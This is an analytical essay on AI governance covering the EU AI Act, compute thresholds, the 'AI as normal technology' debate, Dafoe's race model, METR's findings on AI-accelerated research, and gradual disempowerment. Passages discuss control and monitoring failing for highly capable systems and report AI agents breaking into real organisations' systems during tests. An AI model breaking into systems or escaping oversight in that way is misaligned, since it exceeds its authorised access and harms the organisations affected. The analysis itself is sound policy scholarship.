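The first draft of the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

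These models were difficult to classify by purpose because they have none. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts them with a model trained to find faulty parts on a production line. Developers train a general-purpose model on very large amounts of data without a predefined task, and other companies then build it into many kinds of products. Those companies need help from the developer. For example, a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model has to check it for bias without having seen the data used to train the model.

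The Act therefore requires the makers of all general-purpose models to document their models, give information to the firms that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models that might pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm across the EU, have further duties. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3*, a guide for businesses, mentions adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), cybersecurity and incident reporting.

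Article 51 presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the number as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. With the same text, a model of 100 billion parameters would have come in just under it, at 9.4 × 10²⁴.

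The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do or how people will use it. The main international convention on safety at sea similarly applies many of its rules to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, whatever they carry, partly because an inspector can measure a ship before anyone knows where it will sail. Tonnage remains a stable measure of a ship's size, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The Commission can change the threshold or add a model below it to the group, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model does not belong there.

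### The position in late 2026

The AI Act applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were behind schedule, as were some of the national authorities. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

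| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine the makers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems for sexual images without consent and for child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Since August 2026, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models and order a company to change or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

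The omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of many applications whose provider also made the underlying model. The Office's officials can enter offices, examine records and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

As of October 2026, most of the duties that lawmakers based on purpose are not yet in force, while those they added for models without a purpose are. This is because the standards were late, not because anyone decided that purpose mattered less. But the delay suggests a problem with relying on standards. Engineers wrote good standards for boilers after decades of experience with them, and a committee may struggle to write one for a product that changes substantially every year.

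### A triage assistant

Suppose a small company sells an AI assistant to hospital emergency departments. A nurse types in what is wrong with each new patient, and the program suggests who should be seen first. The company built the program on a language model that it rents from a large developer, and training that model took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The developer's duties already apply. It must test the model for large-scale dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, although a hospital may learn very little from these tests about how the model handles chest pain. It must also document the model for the company. Under the European Union's new wording, the developer and the company must set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the company needs to meet its own obligations.

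The company's duties depend on what it says the assistant does. The European Commission classes a tool that triages emergency patients without making a clinical assessment as high-risk, so the company's duties start in December 2027, and it can normally check its own compliance. If the assistant interprets symptoms to guide treatment, it is probably also a medical device, and an outside body has to inspect it. A system in both groups goes through the medical device procedure. The AI duties for devices don't start until August 2028, but the provider of such a system would be wise to plan for December 2027.

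A program that only transcribed emergency calls would not be high-risk under this heading, even if it picked out keywords. But if the company sold transcription and ranking as parts of one system, the whole system would be high-risk under draft guidelines described by Osborne Clarke, another law firm.

To show that the assistant works, the company might test it on the records of 2,000 past patients, 100 of whom turned out to need immediate care. If it puts 96 of those 100 at the front, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 90 to 98 per cent. A hospital can compare that with how its nurses did on the same patients. Such evidence suits a tool with one job, but it holds only for similar patients and for the version of the model that the company tested, and developers often replace their models within months. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are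 exempt until their design changes significantly, or until August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. Companies will therefore have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

If a patient dies because the program ranked her too low, her family might blame the hospital for poor supervision, the company for a faulty product or the developer for a faulty component. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several makers are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them and leave the makers to divide the cost. Such liability suits harms that are traceable and small enough for a company to pay for. It is a weaker restraint on a company whose product could cause far more damage than the company is worth.

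A hospital could also do without the assistant and tell its nurses to rank patients with an ordinary chatbot. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the hospital would become the provider and take on a provider's duties. The original provider would have to help it with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The law therefore gives makers of very flexible tools a good reason to rule out high-risk uses explicitly.

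### AI as normal technology

The best-known general argument for treating AI as an ordinary technology is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people can control AI with institutions and methods much like the ones they already have. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

They base this on a distinction between what AI can do and what it does in the world. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from one to the other into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model, and companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only some of them. In *A guide to understanding AI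 as normal technology*, a sequel from later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of the delay are well known.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arrive when people deploy it, so governments and professions have many opportunities to intervene in the later stages. In medicine, one of their examples, an American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this includes uses such as dictating notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to discourage doctors from handing over their judgement.

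Their separate argument about safety is that people can keep control of AI systems even if nobody learns how to give those systems reliably good aims. An operator can restrict what a system can access, monitor it and require a person to approve important steps. In the guide, they say that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

For deliberate misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience* to *non-proliferation*. Non-proliferation means keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them, usually by limiting who may build or release them. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits as knowledge spreads, and they worry that the limits would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. Resilience means strengthening society's defences at the point where the harm would occur. Like Plato's pilot, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish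 an honest customer from a fraudster, but an email provider can often identify the fraud when the same message goes to thousands of strangers.

The argument is strong for email, where defenders can update a filter within hours. It is weaker for a new disease, because vaccines take months to make and distribute. Governments could also restrict the few abilities that are hardest to defend against while improving defences in general.

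Narayanan and Kapoor consistently combine parts of the craft view and the driver view. They agree with the driver view about the scale of AI's effects, which they compare to electricity's. But they reject technological determinism and agree with the craft view that human choices are central. They also write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to the systems themselves, which joins a claim about what limits AI now to a claim about what ought to limit it. Slow institutions may in fact limit AI, but a rule that a person must approve each decision lasts only as long as people want to keep it, and a company that drops the rule may work faster than its competitors.

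### Replies and common ground

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair logical point, because slow adoption gives people time to prepare but doesn't determine how large the eventual change will be. She also thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for the opposite reason, because strong defences are more urgent when a technology is as unusual as AI.

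In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman objects that AI is much harder to know than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that its social effects are unpredictable, and mention that most observers were surprised by the harm flattering chatbots did to some people. They take this as a reason for resilience, since nobody can write rules in advance for effects nobody foresees. But the same uncertainty makes it harder to be confident that the effects will stay manageable.

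*AI 2027* poses the most direct challenge. It describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote it, thinks the argument depends on such self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed in their essay. They replied in the guide that the main obstacles lie outside the systems, so better technical designs cannot remove them. They also thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere near this kind of self-improvement, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. That footnote matters more now because AI systems do a growing share of AI research.

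In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, including three *AI 2027* authors, published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, online in the magazine *Asterisk*. They define *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

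This leaves mainly a factual dispute over whether developers can build such a system in a laboratory or it would have to learn slowly from use in the world. The two sides also disagree about control. *AI 2027* accepts that restrictions and monitoring work for weaker systems but expects them to fail as systems become much more capable than their supervisors.

Their agreements on policy do not depend on who is right about the dates. They all think that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, that independent auditors should test the most advanced models, and that a secret burst of rapid progress inside a company would be dangerous. They also agree that nobody has yet solved the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values, so people should treat every system as possibly unreliable in this respect.

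Whether AI is seen as normal or exceptional also matters to lawmakers. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt existing rules if AI is normal but may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional. The EU extended its existing product law and also created a new institution, the AI Office. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is not a reason to oppose laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes, according to a legal review in Jotwell.

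### A model with no single purpose

The French AI safety centre CeSIA's *Governance Foundations* says that governments usually assume they can predict how people will use a technology, control its development and regulate its particular uses. All three assumptions are less reliable for general models. These models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not expect, users find new purposes for them, and copies spread. CeSIA concludes that permits for particular applications will not be enough.

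Electricity has countless uses, and governments manage it reasonably well with rules for wiring, appliances and workplaces, so generality alone does not make a technology hard to govern. But a chatbot differs from an appliance because its user can change its purpose by typing a sentence. A manufacturer builds a toaster to make toast, and its owner would need tools and some skill to turn it into anything else.

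The new bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent are a partial answer. They cover systems sold for that purpose, and also systems never meant for it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and they lack adequate safeguards. The maker is then responsible for what people will predictably do, whatever the instructions say. This is closer to King Thamus's question about writing than to the flute player's question about flutes. But lawmakers could write this rule because they already knew about the harm, and they cannot write one for a use that nobody has thought of.

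### Systems that act beyond the assigned task

An AI agent can take steps that neither its maker nor its user chose. The European Commission says that agents are not a separate category under the AI Act, because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. The Act therefore applies to agents, but it is still unclear whether a description of purpose can capture what an agent might do. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

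People have always assumed that a tool stays on its task. Even the shuttles Aristotle imagined working without a weaver did nothing but weave. If an AI agent goes beyond its task, deciding who is responsible is the easier problem, since courts have long held employers liable for some things their employees did without orders, and owners for damage done by their animals. Approving an agent in advance is harder, because an inspector can check how often a triage assistant ranks patients correctly but cannot list everything an agent with access to the hospital's network might try.

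The EU deals with this mainly through its rules for models. Under a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, makers of the most powerful models should assess the risk of losing control of them, whatever products they end up in. Narayanan and Kapoor would add strict permissions, which is good advice for many products. A triage assistant that can only reorder a list for a nurse to read will do limited damage, whatever else its model could do. But customers pay more for an agent that can also order tests, book beds and write to other departments, so companies that sell agents have a reason to loosen the permissions.

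## Governing AI as a change of epoch

People who see AI as a driver of history mainly ask whether it will determine which states are powerful and what those states will need from their citizens, questions that an inspector approving a hospital's triage assistant does not have to ask. This focus leads them to plan by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution rather than with infusion pumps. Since that revolution took generations, they look decades ahead, and over decades rivalry between states seems to matter more than the conduct of any one company. They also spend much of their time on unlikely but extreme outcomes, because a change on this scale could end very badly.

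None of these steps strictly follows from the one before. Someone could compare AI with the Industrial Revolution and still conclude that the best model for governing AI is the factory inspector, whom Britain introduced in 1833, during that revolution.

### What counts as transformative

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that makes charitable grants, was deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, asked how large an impact any cause could conceivably have. He thought of hundreds of billions of dollars a year for most American policy reforms, but of the largest changes in history for AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) therefore defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

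He added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition;
- it could do the jobs that made up most full-time work in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people;
- it could itself be the main driver, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

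None of these tests requires a machine with a humanlike mind, or even with most human abilities. But people could apply only the test about jobs while the change was happening. The other two depend on what later generations credit with the change, and a careful observer in Britain in 1800 would have had little reason to pick the steam engine. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls the existing definitions, including Karnofsky's, somewhat ambiguous. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people misunderstood its definition, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution".

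Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10 per cent, but was highly confident only that it was at least 1 per cent. He relied mostly on long conversations with a few researchers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. He warned that they were not a representative sample.

A simple calculation shows why such rough figures were enough for him. Suppose the change would matter a thousand times as much as the best ordinary reform. At 10 per cent it counts for a hundred times as much as achieving that reform for certain, and at 1 per cent it still counts for ten times as much. This kind of reasoning is appealing because the change remains the priority even if the probability estimate is ten times too high. However, it would also remain the priority at one in five hundred, a level at which nobody can tell an estimate from a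 guess. The calculation also shows only that the subject is important, not that anybody knows how to improve the outcome.

This way of thinking has shaped a field. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes the field's aim as helping the world choose what role advanced AI will have and "navigate the transition to that world". Its list of ways to forecast AI includes the history of economic growth over many centuries, which a regulator of medical devices would normally have little reason to consult.

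### Dafoe's three lenses

In *AI Governance*, a 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe tries to explain how AI would cause a revolution, which comparisons with past revolutions do not do. He considers AI as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, and presents his findings as hypotheses.

The general purpose lens covers much of the same ground as Garfinkel's and Ding's work on electricity, but Dafoe adds more about politics. Workers and firms that expect to lose from a technology may resist it before they have lost anything, and a country that expects to fall behind may become aggressive. He also points out that the last two centuries were good for workers and liberal institutions partly because industrial machines made workers more valuable. A technology that made workers less valuable could harm both.

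He uses the information lens to look at who can reach and watch whom. A company spends heavily to build a map service and then serves each extra user for almost nothing, so a few firms tend to take most of the market. Incomes become less equal, although a billionaire uses much the same maps, films and games as someone on a median wage. Information technology also shifts power between people who give orders and people who carry them out. The telegraph and radio took away much of the independence of ambassadors and ships' captains. Autonomous weapons could let a commander do without officers, who might refuse to shoot civilians.

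Dafoe considers the intelligence lens the least developed but the most important. He defines an intelligence technology as any innovation in the ability to solve cognitive tasks. An abacus is one, and the craft view describes it well because it has a narrow use and does nothing without a user. But Dafoe also includes markets, bureaucracies and a king's chief minister, which act with some independence and may not do what their principals want. Enron's managers hid its losses from shareholders, and President Kennedy struggled to control his military chiefs during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI system might be far more capable than the person in charge of it, who might not know what to ask.

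The analogy is helpful, but it leaves out that the people in a bureaucracy have families, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse orders, which has made human organisations easier to control. Dafoe lists whistleblowers as one remedy, and it is hard to say what would replace them in an organisation made up mostly of copies of one model.

### From side effects to global institutions

Dafoe asks how far a technology's side effects reach and then looks for an institution that covers that area, so he does not think every use of AI needs a global authority. A self-driving car mainly endangers other people on the road, so traffic safety agencies can regulate it if they learn some new methods. For cases like this, his position is close to the EU's approach.

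No institution has broad enough authority to manage side effects that fall on rival great powers. Scholars of international relations call this condition *anarchy*, meaning that no higher authority can enforce an agreement between states. Each state arms itself to be safe, which makes the others feel less safe.

To estimate how much risk rivals would accept in a race for AI, Dafoe borrows a model of an auction in which every bidder pays, including the loser. The bids are levels of risk, and the prize is a decisive lead. In a simple version, each of two leaders knows privately what the prize is worth to him, and this value *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both follow the same bidding rule *b*, a leader who bids as though his value were *z* wins with probability *z*, so he expects to gain

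$$vz - b(z)$$

Neither leader can do better by pretending to have a different value if the rule is

$$b(v) = \frac{v^2}{2}$$

The average bid is then 1/6 and the average value is 1/2, so on average the leaders risk a third of what the prize is worth. Dafoe describes a leader who thinks that winning would be as much better than the present as the present is than nuclear war. He concludes that such a leader should be willing to accept up to a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war.

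In this version, a third is an average, and a leader who valued the prize most highly would risk half its value. Bidders in an auction also pay separately, but a nuclear war would kill people in both countries and in many others that were not in the race. Dafoe expects real races to be worse than the model, because leaders are overconfident, care about honour and cannot see what precautions their rivals take. According to Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. The match with the model is a coincidence, but Kennedy's estimate suggests that leaders sometimes knowingly run risks of this size.

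States could reduce the risk by dropping out of the race, agreeing on limits, or having an impartial organisation check compliance. But an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal something useful to it. Dafoe thinks AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it has many more civilian uses, is worth more and is already in more hands. Extra warheads also eventually add little security, while better AI might keep adding power. As evidence that countries can stop at a small arsenal, he cites China, which kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades. China has since built well beyond that number, so even the nuclear case may be less stable than he supposed.

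He concludes that strong global institutions may eventually be necessary to avoid the worst risks of great-power competition, though building them would be harder than anything states have done before. He also acknowledges that a powerful global authority could become a global tyranny. In 1946 a group of scientists argued for international control of the atom in a book called *One World or None*. States never created such a control, and the catastrophe has not happened. Dafoe thinks that the scientists may still have been right about the logic. Eighty years of survival is in fact weak evidence against them. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be

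$$0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$$

At a tenth of that risk, the chance of survival would be 92 per cent, only about twice as high. Survival is therefore weak evidence for the lower risk.

### One premise, two strategies

The belief that AI will decide which states are powerful can lead a government to race or to seek joint restraint. If the leader in AI will dominate the century, a government has a strong reason to make sure that it leads, and an equally strong reason to fear a hurried race in which somebody might deploy a system that nobody can control. Companies and leaders who all think AI is extremely important have disagreed about how fast to develop it. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its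 own development*.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, a stable agreement 60, losing 20 and a catastrophe 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, but there is a probability *r* that the race ends in catastrophe. If the country restrains itself, there is a probability *q* that its rival does too. Otherwise the rival takes its time and wins safely. The two strategies are then worth

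$$\text{race} = 60(1-r), \qquad \text{restraint} = 20 + 40q$$

Restraint is better if *q* is greater than 1 − 1.5*r*. The country needs to be more than 85 per cent confident in its rival if the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, but only more than 40 per cent confident if the risk is 40 per cent. The figures are invented, but multiplying every payoff by ten would not change either threshold. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to prefer a race or a treaty. That choice requires evidence about accidents and about whether each side could catch the other cheating.

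People also use the race to argue for other things. Dafoe mentions Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, where he planned to answer proposals to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

### Does AI research now speed itself up?

Both strategies depend on AI having larger or faster effects than steam or electricity did. The main reason to expect such effects is that AI systems do part of the research that produces the next AI systems. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, but they did not design better steam engines.

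Such a loop can speed up or run down. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles a laboratory's research speed, but that the next doubling takes *k* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before. If *k* is 3, the doublings might take 12 months, then 18, then 27. If *k* is 1.5 they take 12 months, 9 and then less than 7, and the whole endless series would fit into

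$$\frac{12}{1-0.75} = 48 \text{ months}$$

No real process could do that, because chips, electricity and slow experiments would limit it. Whether *k* is above or below 2 still matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model, Claude, was leading. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A larger share does not necessarily mean faster progress, and Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

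METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, soon gave a higher estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

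Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace had risen to 1.9 times the earlier rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, just short of the threshold, but the margin of error extends well past it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

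Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees thought its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The most serious limitation is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

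METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, less than a year away. But a single increase in pace is consistent with both a continuing acceleration and a jump that has already happened. Distinguishing between them would require seeing whether the pace rises again.

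### Tasks with a clear answer

METR's best-known measure has a similar limitation. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In METR's measurements this rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about twelve hours for a model released in February 2026. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

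$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* were 1, a model with a twelve-hour horizon would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of three hours or less. For 98 per cent, the limit would be about fifteen minutes. An employer who cannot tolerate mistakes may therefore get much less use from a model with a long horizon than they would expect from that figure.

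By May 2026 the tests had become too easy for the best models, and METR considered any measurement above sixteen hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure that November, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

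This weakness matters for the feedback loop because choosing what to study is part of research. If only some of the work sped up, the total gain would be limited, as with software releases.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the tasks AI can handle there are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. However, METR's finding of a doubled pace concerns only Anthropic, and Naam has hardly any data on that company, which has not published comparable figures. Models may be improving twice as fast on clear tasks while messy work inside companies changes slowly.

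### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists before 2100. Assuming that it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, or 2047 among *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records. The survey used a demanding definition, which required AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Members of the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, expect strong AGI much sooner. In late 2025, their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035.

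Some of the gap comes from method. AI Futures extrapolates trends such as METR's and adds a feedback loop, while the institute collects the judgements of many people who choose their own methods. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, while Naam's comparison suggests that extrapolating from benchmarks overestimates what AI can do at work. Neither set of forecasts takes METR's November findings into account.

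Even the slower forecast is less reassuring than its date suggests, because an 80 per cent chance of arrival, with half of that falling before 2050, gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, twenty-five years after Hiroshima. If an agreement on AI took as long, a government that started in 2026 would finish at about the time the median expert expects AGI, and many years after the date in the AI Futures forecast.

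### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without a race or a rapid feedback loop, the sources of danger discussed so far. Dafoe had raised a similar worry, which he called *value erosion*, that competition gradually favours whatever wins over whatever is good. The paper develops this worry into an argument about why large institutions have served people at all.

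They think this happened partly because institutions needed people. American consumers account for about 70 per cent of the country's spending, and roughly 60 per cent of its income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they mostly earn by doing work that companies need. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him. Culture has a similar limit, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear along with them.

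If AI did most of this work, people would still vote and shop, but the institutions would have less reason to respond. Companies and governments that insisted on human workers and human decisions would fall behind those that did not. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for some time as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI takes over the last ones, so higher pay in the early years would not show that people were safe.

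Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only shift the problem, because people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. They compare this with *rentier states*, whose governments get their revenue from oil and can ignore their citizens.

Rentier states come closest to testing this argument, and the evidence from them is mixed. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that dependence on oil had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears after the 1970s, when governments took most of the oil revenue away from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that a state can go on serving people it needs less, at least if strong institutions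 exist before the money arrives.

Needing people has not always made rulers treat them well, either. After the Black Death, workers were scarce across Europe. In the west many peasants gained better wages and more freedom, but over the following centuries landlords east of the Elbe forced peasants into harsher serfdom. Slave owners depended completely on their slaves. People gain from being needed only when they can withhold what others need, which usually requires some organisation or somewhere else to go. The argument is more convincing if it is about this power to refuse rather than usefulness itself.

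### Conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios like Kulveit's leave out much of what usually happens when technology threatens people. He objects that the feedback in Kulveit's scenario only ever makes things worse. People lose influence, which makes them lose more, and hardly anybody fights back. He considers this a form of technological determinism.

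Jedlička expects interpretation and conflict to change the course of events. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. He imagines one camp of people whose living depends on AI companies and an opposing camp of people who have lost work or independence because of AI. He also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere, because Europe's welfare states and China's ruling party would handle it differently.

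Jedlička also separates two events that writers on AI tend to treat as one. The *technological singularity* is a supposed threshold at which AI's progress transforms everything. He uses *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectation of that threshold is strong enough to redirect the technology, possibly before any machine reaches it. Predicting runaway AI could therefore prevent it. The pauses of 2026 might be an early sign of this, although the idea is hard to test until someone specifies how large a redirection would count.

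His criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that police with AI could predict and prevent unrest. But they mention revolt only briefly, and it has mattered more in the past than their treatment suggests. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little direct effect, but their indirect effect may have been larger. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the Swing Riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the following year.

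Jedlička accepts that a revolt could fail and strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt broke out. His objections weigh heavily against a smooth, worldwide and permanent decline. They are weaker against the claim that people lose a safeguard when institutions stop needing them, because much resistance relies on the same safeguard. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers' work. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking, which worked because the studios needed scripts.

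Votes, laws and ownership depend less directly on labour, and Norway's example suggests they can last. But such protections would probably be easier to win while employers and governments still need people. How long they will need people depends on how fast AI progresses, so the dispute over METR's figures matters even to those who expect no sudden takeover.

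## Whether the course of AI can be altered

A strike, a treaty or a tax affects AI only if developers respond by building something different or building it later. Some people think that once a system that can do an accountant's whole job becomes possible, somebody will soon build it, whatever governments do. Others think nobody can prevent such a system, but people can speed up related work so that, for example, tools for catching its mistakes arrive first. Still others think voters can decide whether firms have good reason to build it instead of a system that makes accountants better at their work.

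### The case for a fixed course

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, according to Fortune.

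Like Heilbroner, they begin with inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the mixture. Peoples with no contact with each other also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and a professional army in a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over ten thousand years.

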